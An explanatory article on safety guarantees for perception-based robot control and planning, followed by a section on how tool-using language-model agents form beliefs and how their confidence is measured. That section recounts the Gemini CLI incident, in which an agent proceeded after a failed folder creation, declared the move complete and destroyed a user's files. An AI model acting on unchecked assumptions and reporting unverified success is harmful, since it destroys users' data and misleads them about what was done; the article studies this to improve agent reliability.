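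DaRePC removed many of the conditions with dim or very bright ambient light. It also removed conditions with near-normal ambient light and a low sun, at an angle of about 14° to 23°, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. In dimmer ambient light, the same low sun helped the network by lighting the runway. Engineers who varied the ambient light and the sun's angle separately could have missed both effects.

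All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions did not. Li and colleagues then allowed a wider range of starting positions, including altitudes from 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m. This time DaRePC returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

The second test used a drone with 12 state variables that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive to fog and light that Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70%. DaRePC needed 23 refinements and accepted only conditions close to clear air and bright light. The drone met the requirement in all 20 simulated flights in those conditions and violated it in 19 of 20 outside them.

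The proof assumes that every output falls within the contract, but the two contracts contained only 92.4% and 72.4% of the sampled outputs. In the 30 successful landings, about 410 of 30,000 outputs fell outside the contract, or 14 per landing on average. The aircraft still stayed within the set of states that DaRePC had computed in all but one landing, presumably because the controller corrected the effects of brief errors. The simulations are good evidence that the aircraft is safe in these conditions, but the proof does not cover a landing in which even one output falls outside the contract.

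Conformal bounds that hold for a whole trajectory can narrow this gap. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a separate bound for each region of the state space, so that all the bounds hold throughout a trajectory with 95% confidence. In a simulation of an underpowered car climbing a hill, using seven regions made the computed sets of reachable states 21% smaller in total than the best time-based bounds did, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

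### Correcting estimates on the road

A contract gives the permitted outputs for a known state, but a moving car has only the output. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract's preimage:

M⁻¹(z) = all states x for which z is in M(x)

If the perception module conforms to its contract, the preimage of its output contains the true state. The controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest state in both the preimage and the invariant set. For example, if the camera reports a gap of 20 m to the car in front, and the contract permits that report for any true gap from 14 to 23 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 14 m.

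Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the system in the invariant set if perception conforms to its contract, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The last assumption suits a car following another, since braking hard enough for a 14 m gap is also enough for 23 m. It suits lane keeping less well, because a lane has an edge on each side. In the earlier example, a car that acts as if it were 1.2 m right of centre steers 0.6 m to the left. If it was really 1.1 m left of centre, it ends up 1.7 m from the centre. The rule is therefore safe for lane keeping only if the preimage is small enough to determine which way to steer.

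In practice, Miao and colleagues learned the preimage directly from about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries give different answers. They took the set of these answers as the preimage, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the true state.

They tested the method in a driving simulator on 54 combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real perception module it was safe in the nine combinations with clear weather, but it left its lane or hit the car in front in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%:

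| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the learned preimage. On separate test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The large difference between controllers suggests that some took the car into states where the preimage was less reliable. With the correction, successful drives took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

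### Inverse perception contracts

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) also maps perception outputs to possible true values, but without a safety requirement. Its inverse perception contract takes an estimate and the robot's own state, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Because the contract describes only the perception error, engineers can combine it with any controller.

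They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad, using a camera to estimate the pad's position. A network learned the ellipsoids from 5,000 measurements, with penalties both for missing the true position and for making the ellipsoid large. The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. Otherwise it flew towards the ellipsoid, stopped at its surface and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, whereas a version that relied on its first estimate did so in only one. However, another measurement isn't guaranteed to be more accurate, so the quadcopter might never land.

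The ellipsoids failed to contain the true position in only 0.19% of test measurements. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. When Sun and colleagues lengthened this delay by increasing the camera's buffer from one to five, the ellipsoids failed 11.05% of the time. None of the network's inputs could have revealed the change.

### Tightening the safety condition

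Engineers can also adapt the controller to the perception error. A control barrier function B(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller may choose only actions for which

rate of change of B ≥ −α · B

where α is a positive constant. B may fall quickly when the system is far from danger but not at all on the boundary, so the safe set is invariant. A filter takes the action that the main controller prefers and replaces it, if necessary, with the closest action that meets the condition.

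This requires the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the condition for an estimate x̂ that is wrong by at most ε:

rate of change of B at x̂ ≥ −α · B(x̂) + ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖)

Here u is the action, and L₁ and L₂ limit how much the terms of the original condition can change between nearby states. Larger actions need a larger margin when their effect depends on the state.

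For the robot approaching the shelf, let B be the distance and let α be 0.5 per second. If the robot's distance estimate is 1.00 m and exact, it may drive at up to 0.5 m/s. If that estimate may be off by 0.25 m, the limit is 0.375 m/s, and it falls to zero when the estimated distance reaches 0.25 m. Here L₂ is zero, because a given speed reduces the distance at the same rate everywhere.

Dean and colleagues also reverse the calculation, as a perception contract does, to find how much error each state can tolerate while a safe action still exists. This shows where the perception module needs more training data. In their model, the error is at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the state, σ reflects the noise in the training labels, and L limits how quickly the error grows with distance. If Lγ is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, a state that tolerates an error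 of 0.2 needs more than 25 nearby examples, and one that tolerates 0.15 needs more than 100. For a state that tolerates 0.1 or less, no number of examples is enough unless the engineers collect them closer to the state.

In simulations of a Segway, a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt made the Segway leave the safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the tightened one. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt, although the error reached 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the tightened filter allowed for. If no action meets the tightened condition, the practical version of the filter allows a violation, with a penalty, and so loses the strict guarantee.

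### What the guarantees depend on

A contract is only as reliable as the samples used to test it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises the early work of Hsieh and colleagues for measuring the share of outputs that conform to the contract without giving a formal bound on coverage. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading that share as the probability that the car is safe, since real roads may differ from the samples. The larger samples in DaRePC reduce statistical error but not this difference. Testing a landing contract under varying light and sun gives no evidence about whether it holds when the lens is dirty. Li and colleagues list changes in the data after deployment as an unsolved problem.

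The proof also holds only if the dynamics are correct and the controller is fixed. If the wind in the lane example can move the car by 0.3 m per step instead of 0.1 m, the tolerance at the edge falls from 1.0 m to 0.6 m. A camera with errors of up to 0.8 m at the edge would still satisfy the old contract, but the car could leave the invariant set.

An alternative is to model the camera as well. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces perception with a learned substitute that generates observations from the state and random inputs, so the verifier can bound every observation the substitute could produce. But the result applies to the real system only if the substitute covers what the real camera would see, and Geng and colleagues note that the validity of such substitutes is still in question.

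Sometimes no perception module can meet the contract. This happens in the middle of the lane if the car must never move further from the centre. A less strict requirement can solve this. Suppose the car only has to move towards the centre when it is more than 0.4 m away, and to stay within 0.4 m once it gets there. A camera with errors of up to 0.2 m is then good enough everywhere.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of requirement to landing aircraft. A measure of the aircraft's deviation from its planned path must keep falling until the deviation is within a small target region, based on a limit of 3.6 m. Perception errors can be too large for this to hold everywhere, so the algorithm excludes lighting and weather conditions until it can prove the requirement for those that remain. It found suitable conditions in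 simulation and with Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports under varying light and amounts of snow. Outside those conditions, the aircraft would need better perception, a more tolerant controller or another way to land.

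## How model error grows along a plan

A perception contract limits the error in an agent's estimate of the present state, but a planner also needs predictions of future states. A learned dynamics model usually makes these one step at a time, using each predicted state as the input to the next, so an early error affects every later prediction.

### From one step to many

Suppose that a model's one-step predictions are never wrong by more than e. After one step, the predicted and true states differ by at most e. At the second step the model starts from a slightly wrong state, so it carries over some of the old error and adds up to e of new error. One step multiplies the old error by at most L, the Lipschitz constant:

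new deviation ≤ L × old deviation + e

Applying this k times from a deviation of zero gives e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹), which adds up to

deviation after k steps ≤ e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the bound is ke. With an error of at most 1 cm per step, the bounds are:

| L | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 20 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 57 cm | 1.4 km |

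When L is below 1, old errors fade and the deviation levels off at e/(1 − L) or less, but when L is above 1, the deviation can grow exponentially. An error in the starting estimate also fades or grows, and *SJEPA* (2026) accounts for it by adding Lᵏ times the initial error to the bound. A camera error of 5 cm adds 0.6 cm to the bound after 20 steps if L is 0.9, but 34 cm if L is 1.1.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave an early bound of this kind for systems with random outcomes, measuring error by the Wasserstein distance. Later papers differ in which Lipschitz constant they use. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the constant of the true dynamics, which engineers seldom know. Its bound requires the one-step error limit to hold at the states the model predicts, which may be unlike any real state. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026)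 uses the learned model's constant, which engineers can at least estimate from the network, and requires the error limit to hold at the states the real system visits.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the errors push the same way and the dynamics amplify them as much as possible. If the errors in a one-dimensional linear system are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm, the deviation after 20 steps has a standard deviation of only 2.3 cm for L = 0.9 and 14.5 cm for L = 1.1. Learned models are often closer to the worst case, because a model that underestimates friction is likely to do so at every step.

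*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that L is usually above 1 when a robot pushes or grasps objects. For example, pushing a block slightly left of its centre turns it one way, and pushing slightly right of centre turns it the other way. The paper proposes predicting the state many steps ahead without predicting the steps in between. If L is 1.1, predicting 20 steps ahead this way gives a tighter bound than going step by step, as long as the error is less than 57 times the one-step error. Other methods keep the step-by-step model but use it only for short predictions. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) monitors how much errors grow over 20 steps, as a practical guide rather than a certified limit.

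### How feedback slows the growth

These bounds apply to a robot that carries out a fixed sequence of actions without checking where it is. Suppose that its next position is 1.1 times its current position plus a push, with an error of up to 1 cm. If the robot measures its deviation from the planned path at every step and reduces the push by 0.6 times that deviation, then

new deviation = 1.1 × old deviation − 0.6 × old deviation + error

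The effective L is now 0.5, so the deviation never exceeds 2 cm. Without feedback it could reach 57 cm after 20 steps.

A planner that ignores this feedback would leave a margin of 57 cm and reject a narrow passage that the robot could easily drive through. The path also affects how well feedback works. The dynamics amplify errors more in some places than in others, and a plan that uses the motors' full strength leaves none for corrections. Many planners therefore optimise a feedback law along with the path. They use both to compute a reachable tube, which consists of the states that the system may occupy at each step if the model's errors stay within their bounds. The plan is safe if the whole tube avoids every obstacle.

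### Trusted domains and contraction

A tube is reliable only if its error bound is correct, and a learned model is usually least accurate far from its training data. In 2020 Knuth and colleagues therefore defined a trusted domain of every combination of state and action within a chosen distance of a training example. They estimated how quickly the model's error can change with distance. In their illustration, the largest training error is 0.116, the error changes by at most 0.192 per unit of distance, and no point in the domain is more than 0.363 from an example. The error is therefore at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363 = 0.186 anywhere in the domain.

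Their feedback law chooses the action that, according to the model, returns the robot to its path in one step. This makes the effective L zero, so the deviation never exceeds the one-step error. In a simulated system with two state variables, the guaranteed limit was 0.215. Across 70 trials, the largest deviation per trial averaged 0.099 with feedback and 12.8 without it.

Feedback helps only where the model correctly predicts the effects of the corrections. In the same system, when a planner ignored the trusted domain, its largest deviation averaged 8.7 even with feedback. On a simulated quadrotor, feedback increased that planner's average largest deviation from 4.3 to 10.6.

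Returning to the path in one step requires at least as many controls as state variables, which rules out most vehicles. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) removed this requirement with a controller based on contraction. The controller makes any two trajectories of the learned model approach each other at some minimum rate, measured by a learned distance.

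Model error lowers this rate, because a robot that strays from its path may also move further from the training data. The published constants imply that the rate falls from 0.0625 to about 0.02 for a simulated rope with 22 state variables, and that it is negative for a quadrotor. With a negative rate, the guaranteed tube can keep widening, so a long plan may not fit inside the trusted domain.

Chou and colleagues compared their planner with simpler assumptions about the model's error. The table gives the number of trials in which the system left its tube:

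| Assumed model error | Tube kept in trusted domain? | Car, 50 trials | Quadrotor, 65 trials | Rope, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with distance from the data | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | Yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | Yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | No plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error | No | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Grows with distance from the data | No | 43 | 65 | 9 |

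When the planner used the largest training error as the model's error everywhere, it was too cautious to find any plan for the quadrotor. For the rope, it was not cautious enough, because errors between the training examples could be larger than that.

These planners need to know the state. Chou, Ozay and Berenson extended their approach to camera images in 2022, but Nath and colleagues point out that estimating a state from images can require many images labelled with the true state. For a rope or a cloth, it may not be clear which variables make up the state.

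### SLS²: tubes in a latent space

SLS², which Nath and colleagues published in June 2026, is a planner that learns its state variables from images. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a latent, a short list of numbers. The latent has 5 numbers for a simple two-joint arm and 12 for the other two tasks in their safety tests. One image does not show how fast things are moving, so the planner's state also includes the change in the latent since the previous image.

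A second network predicts the next state from the current state and an action. During training it predicts five steps ahead from its own predictions, so the training penalises compounded errors directly. In tests without safety constraints, the two-joint arm reached its goal in 83.5% of trials with this training, compared with 24.5% when the network was trained on single steps.

SLS² then calibrates the model's errors. A residual e is the true next state minus the predicted one, and a covariance matrix Σ describes how large residuals typically are in each direction. Split conformal prediction gives a limit q on the score eᵀΣ⁻¹e, and the error set is

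all e for which eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ q

This is an ellipsoid. If q is 9 and the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.03 in two perpendicular directions, the ellipsoid extends 0.03 and 0.09 from its centre in those directions. Allowing each step a risk of δ/T limits the total risk over a plan of T steps to δ.

To build the tube, the planner approximates the learned model near the planned path by a linear one. Matrices A and B give the effects of small changes in the state and the action. For an error made at step j, let Φˢ(k, j) describe the resulting deviation of the state at step k, and Φᵘ(k, j) the correction to the action. The two must satisfy

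Φˢ(k + 1, j) = A Φˢ(k, j) + B Φᵘ(k, j)

In the earlier example, A is 1.1, B is 1 and the correction is −0.6 times the deviation. An error of 1 cm therefore adds 1 cm to the deviation at the next step, then 0.5 cm, then 0.25 cm. Adding the effects of all earlier errors gives the tube, which here never extends more than 2 cm from the path.

Control engineers call this approach system level synthesis. The tube depends on ordinary feedback gains through long products of matrices, which makes the gains difficult to optimise. The equation for Φ is linear once A and B are fixed, so using Φ makes it much easier to optimise the path and the tube together.

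The planner also needs to know which latents are unsafe. Nath and colleagues train a classifier on labelled images to give each latent a score c, which is higher for safer states. They calibrate a threshold η on images of violations, so that a new violation scores above η with only a small probability. Each planned state must then satisfy

c ≥ η + τ

where τ is the most by which deviations within the tube could lower the score, according to the linear approximation. If η is 0.2 and τ is 0.3, the planned state needs a score of at least 0.5.

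Finally, the whole tube must stay inside the trusted domain, a larger ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states. SLS² plans five or ten steps ahead and replans at every step.

### What the theorem guarantees

Nath and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state and action over the T steps stays in its tube. By Boole's inequality, all T residuals are inside their ellipsoids with at least this probability, and the tube contains every path such residuals can produce.

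The proof assumes that when the robot follows its plan, the score of each residual is exchangeable with the calibration scores. This is doubtful because the calibration data come from expert controllers and randomised movements, not from the planner's search. The larger ellipsoid keeps the states familiar but does not restrict the actions in the same way.

The calibration data may also make the model look more accurate than it is. The main text describes them as held out, but according to the appendix, they come from the same expert runs as the training data. Errors are usually smaller on training data than on new data, so the ellipsoids could be too small.

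The theorem also requires the error set at the state the robot actually reaches to fit inside the set the planner used. This always holds in the two tasks where the ellipsoid is the same everywhere, but it is not guaranteed for the two-joint arm, where a network changes the ellipsoid's shape from state to state. The theorem adds no margin for the difference between the learned model and its linear approximation.

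The chosen risk was 10% in two tasks but 40% in the rope task. Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee for the rope task is therefore at most 60% over ten steps. Its recorded runs average about 80 steps.

Staying in the tube doesn't guarantee safety, because a learned classifier determines which latents count as safe. Its threshold limits the share of sampled violations that it labels safe. But the planner searches for states with acceptable scores, so any violations it reaches will tend to be ones that the classifier has wrongly labeled safe.

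### How much the tubes helped

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in simulation on three tasks, each with a safety constraint. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must not fold its second link back too far. In Cube, an arm must carry a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In Rope, two arms must move a rope without touching a bump on the table. The most informative comparison is with the same planner without tubes, which sets τ to zero but keeps the classifier's threshold and the larger ellipsoid.

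| Task | Planner | Safe | Safe and reached the goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | SLS² | 100% | 100% | 0.360 s |
| Reacher | Without tubes | 100% | 97.22% | 0.360 s |
| Cube | SLS² | 94.29% | 94.29% | 0.359 s |
| Cube | Without tubes | 30.56% | 27.78% | 0.345 s |
| Rope | SLS² | 100% | 88.57% | 0.650 s |
| Rope | Without tubes | 69.44% | 61.11% | 0.597 s |

The paper reports 35 trials per task, although the percentages for the planner without tubes correspond to 36. On Cube, the percentages work out to 33 safe trials out of 35 for SLS² and 11 out of 36 without tubes, a difference far too large to be chance. The perfect score on Rope is less conclusive, because a planner that fails 8% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing all 35 trials safely.

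The larger ellipsoid had little effect on its own. In the planner without tubes, removing it lowered safety to 25% on Cube and raised safety to 77.78% on Rope, a change of two or three trials in each case.

The tubes added at most 9% to the computing time, but planning is still slow. The Cube and Rope data have 20 steps per second, so planning one step takes 7 to 13 times as long as the step itself, even on a powerful graphics card. A simulation can be paused during planning, but this often isn't possible with a real robot. Nath and colleagues tested real robot arms with a rope, but only with a planner that had no tubes or safety constraints.

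### Filters that check another controller's actions

Like the filter on the Segway, a latent safety filter replaces another controller's action if it looks dangerous, but it judges the action from a latent. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter inside a world model. A classifier gives each latent z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent represents a failure. The filter then learns a value that, leaving out a discount factor used in training, is

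V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V(next z) that any action can achieve

The value of a latent is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter allows an action if the predicted next latent has a high enough value, and otherwise replaces it with the safest known action.

The safety filter relies on the world model to predict each next latent state, z, so it can approve a dangerous action when the model wrongly predicts a safe result. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never show a car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into that area, the imagined car suddenly jumps to a safe place.

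Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent and measure their disagreement u. They replace the margin with

the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u)

where κ is a positive constant. Any transition with a disagreement above ε now counts as a failure. Because V looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not escape such a transition. A large reward can outweigh a penalty on uncertainty, but not this limit.

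Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose ε so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions. They acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions:

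| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With a measure that also reacts to noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement to the filter reduced failures by ten percentage points but raised successes by only four. Most of the other avoided failures became runs where the arm did not finish in time. Using the measure that also reacts to noise led to slightly fewer failures but made the robot much less useful.

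### Hazards that the encoder discards

A filter or a tube can't protect against a hazard that is missing from the latent. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian demonstrated this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), using a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The images showed the block, but the world model's encoder, trained without safety labels, left it out of the latent.

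One test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in a block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter using the world model's latent made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116.

They then compared this filter with two others. One used a world model trained partly on safety labels, and the other used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. Conformal calibration limited each filter to accepting about 2% of hazardous actions:

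| Source of the filter's latent | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target only because the target is an average over all hazards. The filter can predict many wall collisions from the ball's position and speed, which it receives directly, and these offset its poor predictions for the block. The separate encoder also made the filter less restrictive. With this filter, the planner reached its goal as often as it did without one, while the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to about 7%.

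The results come from one maze and one world model, and the 2% limit applies only to the random actions in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave the actions that a planner would choose to future work.

They also describe two margins that a safety proof in latent space needs. One covers error in the latent dynamics, the kind that the tubes in SLS² allow for. The other covers how much safety can differ between true states that share a latent. Calculating this second margin requires the true states, which a robot that plans from images does not have.

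## What a tool-using language model believes, and how far its confidence can be trusted

A language-model agent may have no explicit belief about a file or an account, so an observer has to infer what it believes from what it writes and does. An agent that moves files into a folder is acting as if the folder exists, and in that sense it believes the folder exists, even if it never says so.

### A visible log and a hidden state

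The agent works in a loop. The language model reads a log that contains the user's request, everything the model has written since, and everything the tools have returned. It then writes a message or a tool call, such as a command to list a folder. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the log, which the model reads again before its next step.

Oh and colleagues describe turn i of this loop with three formulas:

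Aᵢ ~ P(A | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁)

Eᵢ = h(Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ)

Oᵢ ~ P(O | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)

The agent draws an action A from a probability distribution, the action changes the environment state E, and the agent receives an observation O. E consists of the log, which the agent can read, and the system's database, which it can't read directly. The update h is deterministic in this formulation, but the agent can still be wrong about the result because it depends on the hidden part of E. For example, whether a copy succeeds depends on how much space is left on the other disk.

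When an airline agent rebooks a passenger, it sees only the text that the booking tool returns. Unless it looks the booking up again, it has to trust that the booking changed as reported.

### Five ways a belief goes wrong

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research by the stage at which uncertainty arises, such as planning, tool use, retrieval or memory. Sorting false beliefs by their cause is also useful, because the cause determines whether the agent could find the mistake by rereading its log. The table uses the example of the coding agent about to delete a folder it has copied.

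| What goes wrong | Example | Is the truth in the log? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fails silently | The copy stops halfway and prints no error | No |
| The agent misreads the output | The command prints "31 of 40 files copied" and the agent takes this as success | Yes |
| The information is out of date | The copy was complete, but someone has since added files to the original | No |
| The agent never tests an assumption | The "other disk" is really a shortcut to the same disk | Usually not |
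| The request was ambiguous | The user said "the old folder" and meant a different one | Sometimes |

The software between the model and its tools can cause some of these errors. One programmer, in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, reported seeing such software cut a command's output so short that it was useless, or fail to tell the model that a command had failed. The model may then be wrong even if it reads its log perfectly.

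An agent's own actions can also make its information out of date, for instance when it edits a file and then relies on the version it read earlier. Another programmer in the same discussion described a coding agent that was wrong about what its log contained. It garbled a file, deleted it and set out to rewrite it from memory, but too little of the original was left in its log.

An ambiguous request is different because the hidden fact is what the user wants. Tools may be unable to reveal this, but the agent can ask the user.

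### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for running commands on a user's computer. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's own report, and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives an account based on the transcript. Together they give this sequence:

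1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its contents into a new folder.
2. The agent replied that it could not rename a folder it was inside. It proposed to create the new folder and move the files there.
3. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.
4. It ran commands to move the files into the missing folder.
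5. It listed the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage complete.
6. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the moves. The agent tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed, then told him that they were lost.

It is unclear which kind of error came first. The agent later wrote that mkdir had "likely failed silently", according to a Mashable report in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, but it was guessing from the same log as everyone else. If the command did print an error, either the agent misread it or the surrounding software failed to pass it on.

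The listing in step 5 could not show whether the moves had worked, because the original folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or been destroyed. Suppose the odds before the listing were 50 to 1 that the moves had worked. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities of seeing an empty folder in the two cases. This ratio is about 1, so the odds should have stayed at 50 to 1. Listing the new folder would have shown whether the files had arrived.

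The agent may have been unable to do that. It told Gupta that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and the move command that readers quoted on Hacker News has a destination one level above that folder. If both are accurate, the agent was sending files to a location it could not observe.

How the files disappeared is also in dispute. According to Gupta, Windows renames a file when the destination folder does not exist, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last. Some readers objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and that the transcript showed no file with the expected name. Gupta had written that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help with his analysis. The published accounts all depend on his report and transcript, and Google did not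 respond to Mashable.

The false belief then interfered with the repair. Vanlightly writes that, after reading the transcript, he would hesitate to let such an agent attempt a repair, because it might do more damage.

### Five measures of confidence

An agent could stop before causing damage if its confidence fell whenever its beliefs were doubtful. Researchers measure this confidence in five main ways.

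A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. The first measure averages either the log probabilities of the tokens the model chose or the entropy of the distributions it chose them from. Both versions measure how predictable the wording is. A model that could phrase a correct command in four equally good ways may give each a probability of only 25%.

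The second measure is how often the model's answers agree across several runs on the same log. The third is the model's confidence, stated as a number when asked. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict success from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes. The last uses the probabilities from a second model that is given the agent's proposed action.

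| Measure | What it requires | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities, which many providers hide | Almost none |
| Agreement between samples | Permission to run the model again | One generation per extra sample |
| Stated confidence | A request for a number | A few tokens |
| Probe of activations | The model's weights, and runs labelled as successes or failures | Almost none after training |
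| A second model's probabilities | A second model that exposes its probabilities | One reading of the log and action |

These measures are computed from the log without checking the disk, so if two states of the computer produce the same log, every measure has the same expected value in both. Mootz and colleagues' maze filter likewise made the same decision in both scenes of each pair. When a copy prints no error, the measures can at best indicate how often such copies are complete. Lin and colleagues similarly note that some of the uncertainty from tools and a changing environment cannot be estimated by introspection. The measures are more likely to detect misread output, unsupported guesses and ambiguous requests, because the log contains at least some of the evidence for these.

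Researchers usually score a confidence measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose the confidence scores of successes and failures follow two normal curves of equal width, and an operator sets a threshold that wrongly stops one success in five. The same threshold stops 31% of failures if the AUROC is 0.60, 46% if it is 0.70 and 71% if it is 0.84.

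### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Oh and colleagues tested three inexpensive measures on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a user and changes records in a database. They averaged each measure over the run and compared it with whether the run succeeded:

| Agent and task | Runs that succeeded | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
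|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

For Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks, all three measures were close to chance. Its higher scores on telecom tasks mean little, because only about one run in 29 failed. The correlation between confidence and success was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks.

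Averaging confidence across steps may be part of the problem. If an agent is 99% confident at 49 steps and 30% confident at the decisive one, its average is still 97.6%. But scoring individual points in a run does not necessarily help. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Oh and colleagues suggest that a growing log, often with noisy tool results, inflates an agent's stated confidence.

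A confidence measure can also be well calibrated and nearly useless, as when an agent reports 98% after every copy. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) rescaled token probabilities to match the success rates of small coding agents. For one agent on Python tasks, the resulting confidence differed from the success rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points. But its AUROC was 0.520, where 0.5 is chance, and its mean squared error was 0.230. Reporting the agent's overall success rate of 35.6% every time would have given an error of 0.229.

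### Sampling again, or consulting a second model

An operator deciding whether to let a command run needs a score for that particular command. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) gets this score from a second model that reads the log, the tool descriptions and the agent's proposed call. The second model can be smaller than the agent's own, and it only has to read the call, which is faster than writing one.

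Four scores come from the second model. One is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the call is correct, and another is how strongly it favors the chosen tool over similar ones. The other two concern the values in the call, such as the order number in a refund. The simpler of these is the probability that the second model would have written the same values.

This rewards values that are common in any request, so the other score subtracts the log-probability that the second model assigns to the same value without seeing the request. Suppose that with the request, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 both to a quantity of 1 and to order number 7731. Without it, the model assigns 0.8 to the quantity and 0.0001 to the order number. The difference in natural logarithms is 9.0 for the order number, which the request strongly supports, and 0 for the quantity, which is just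 as likely without the request.

Zhao and colleagues checked the calls by comparing them with known answers or by running them, without using another model to grade them. They tested five unnamed recent models as agents.

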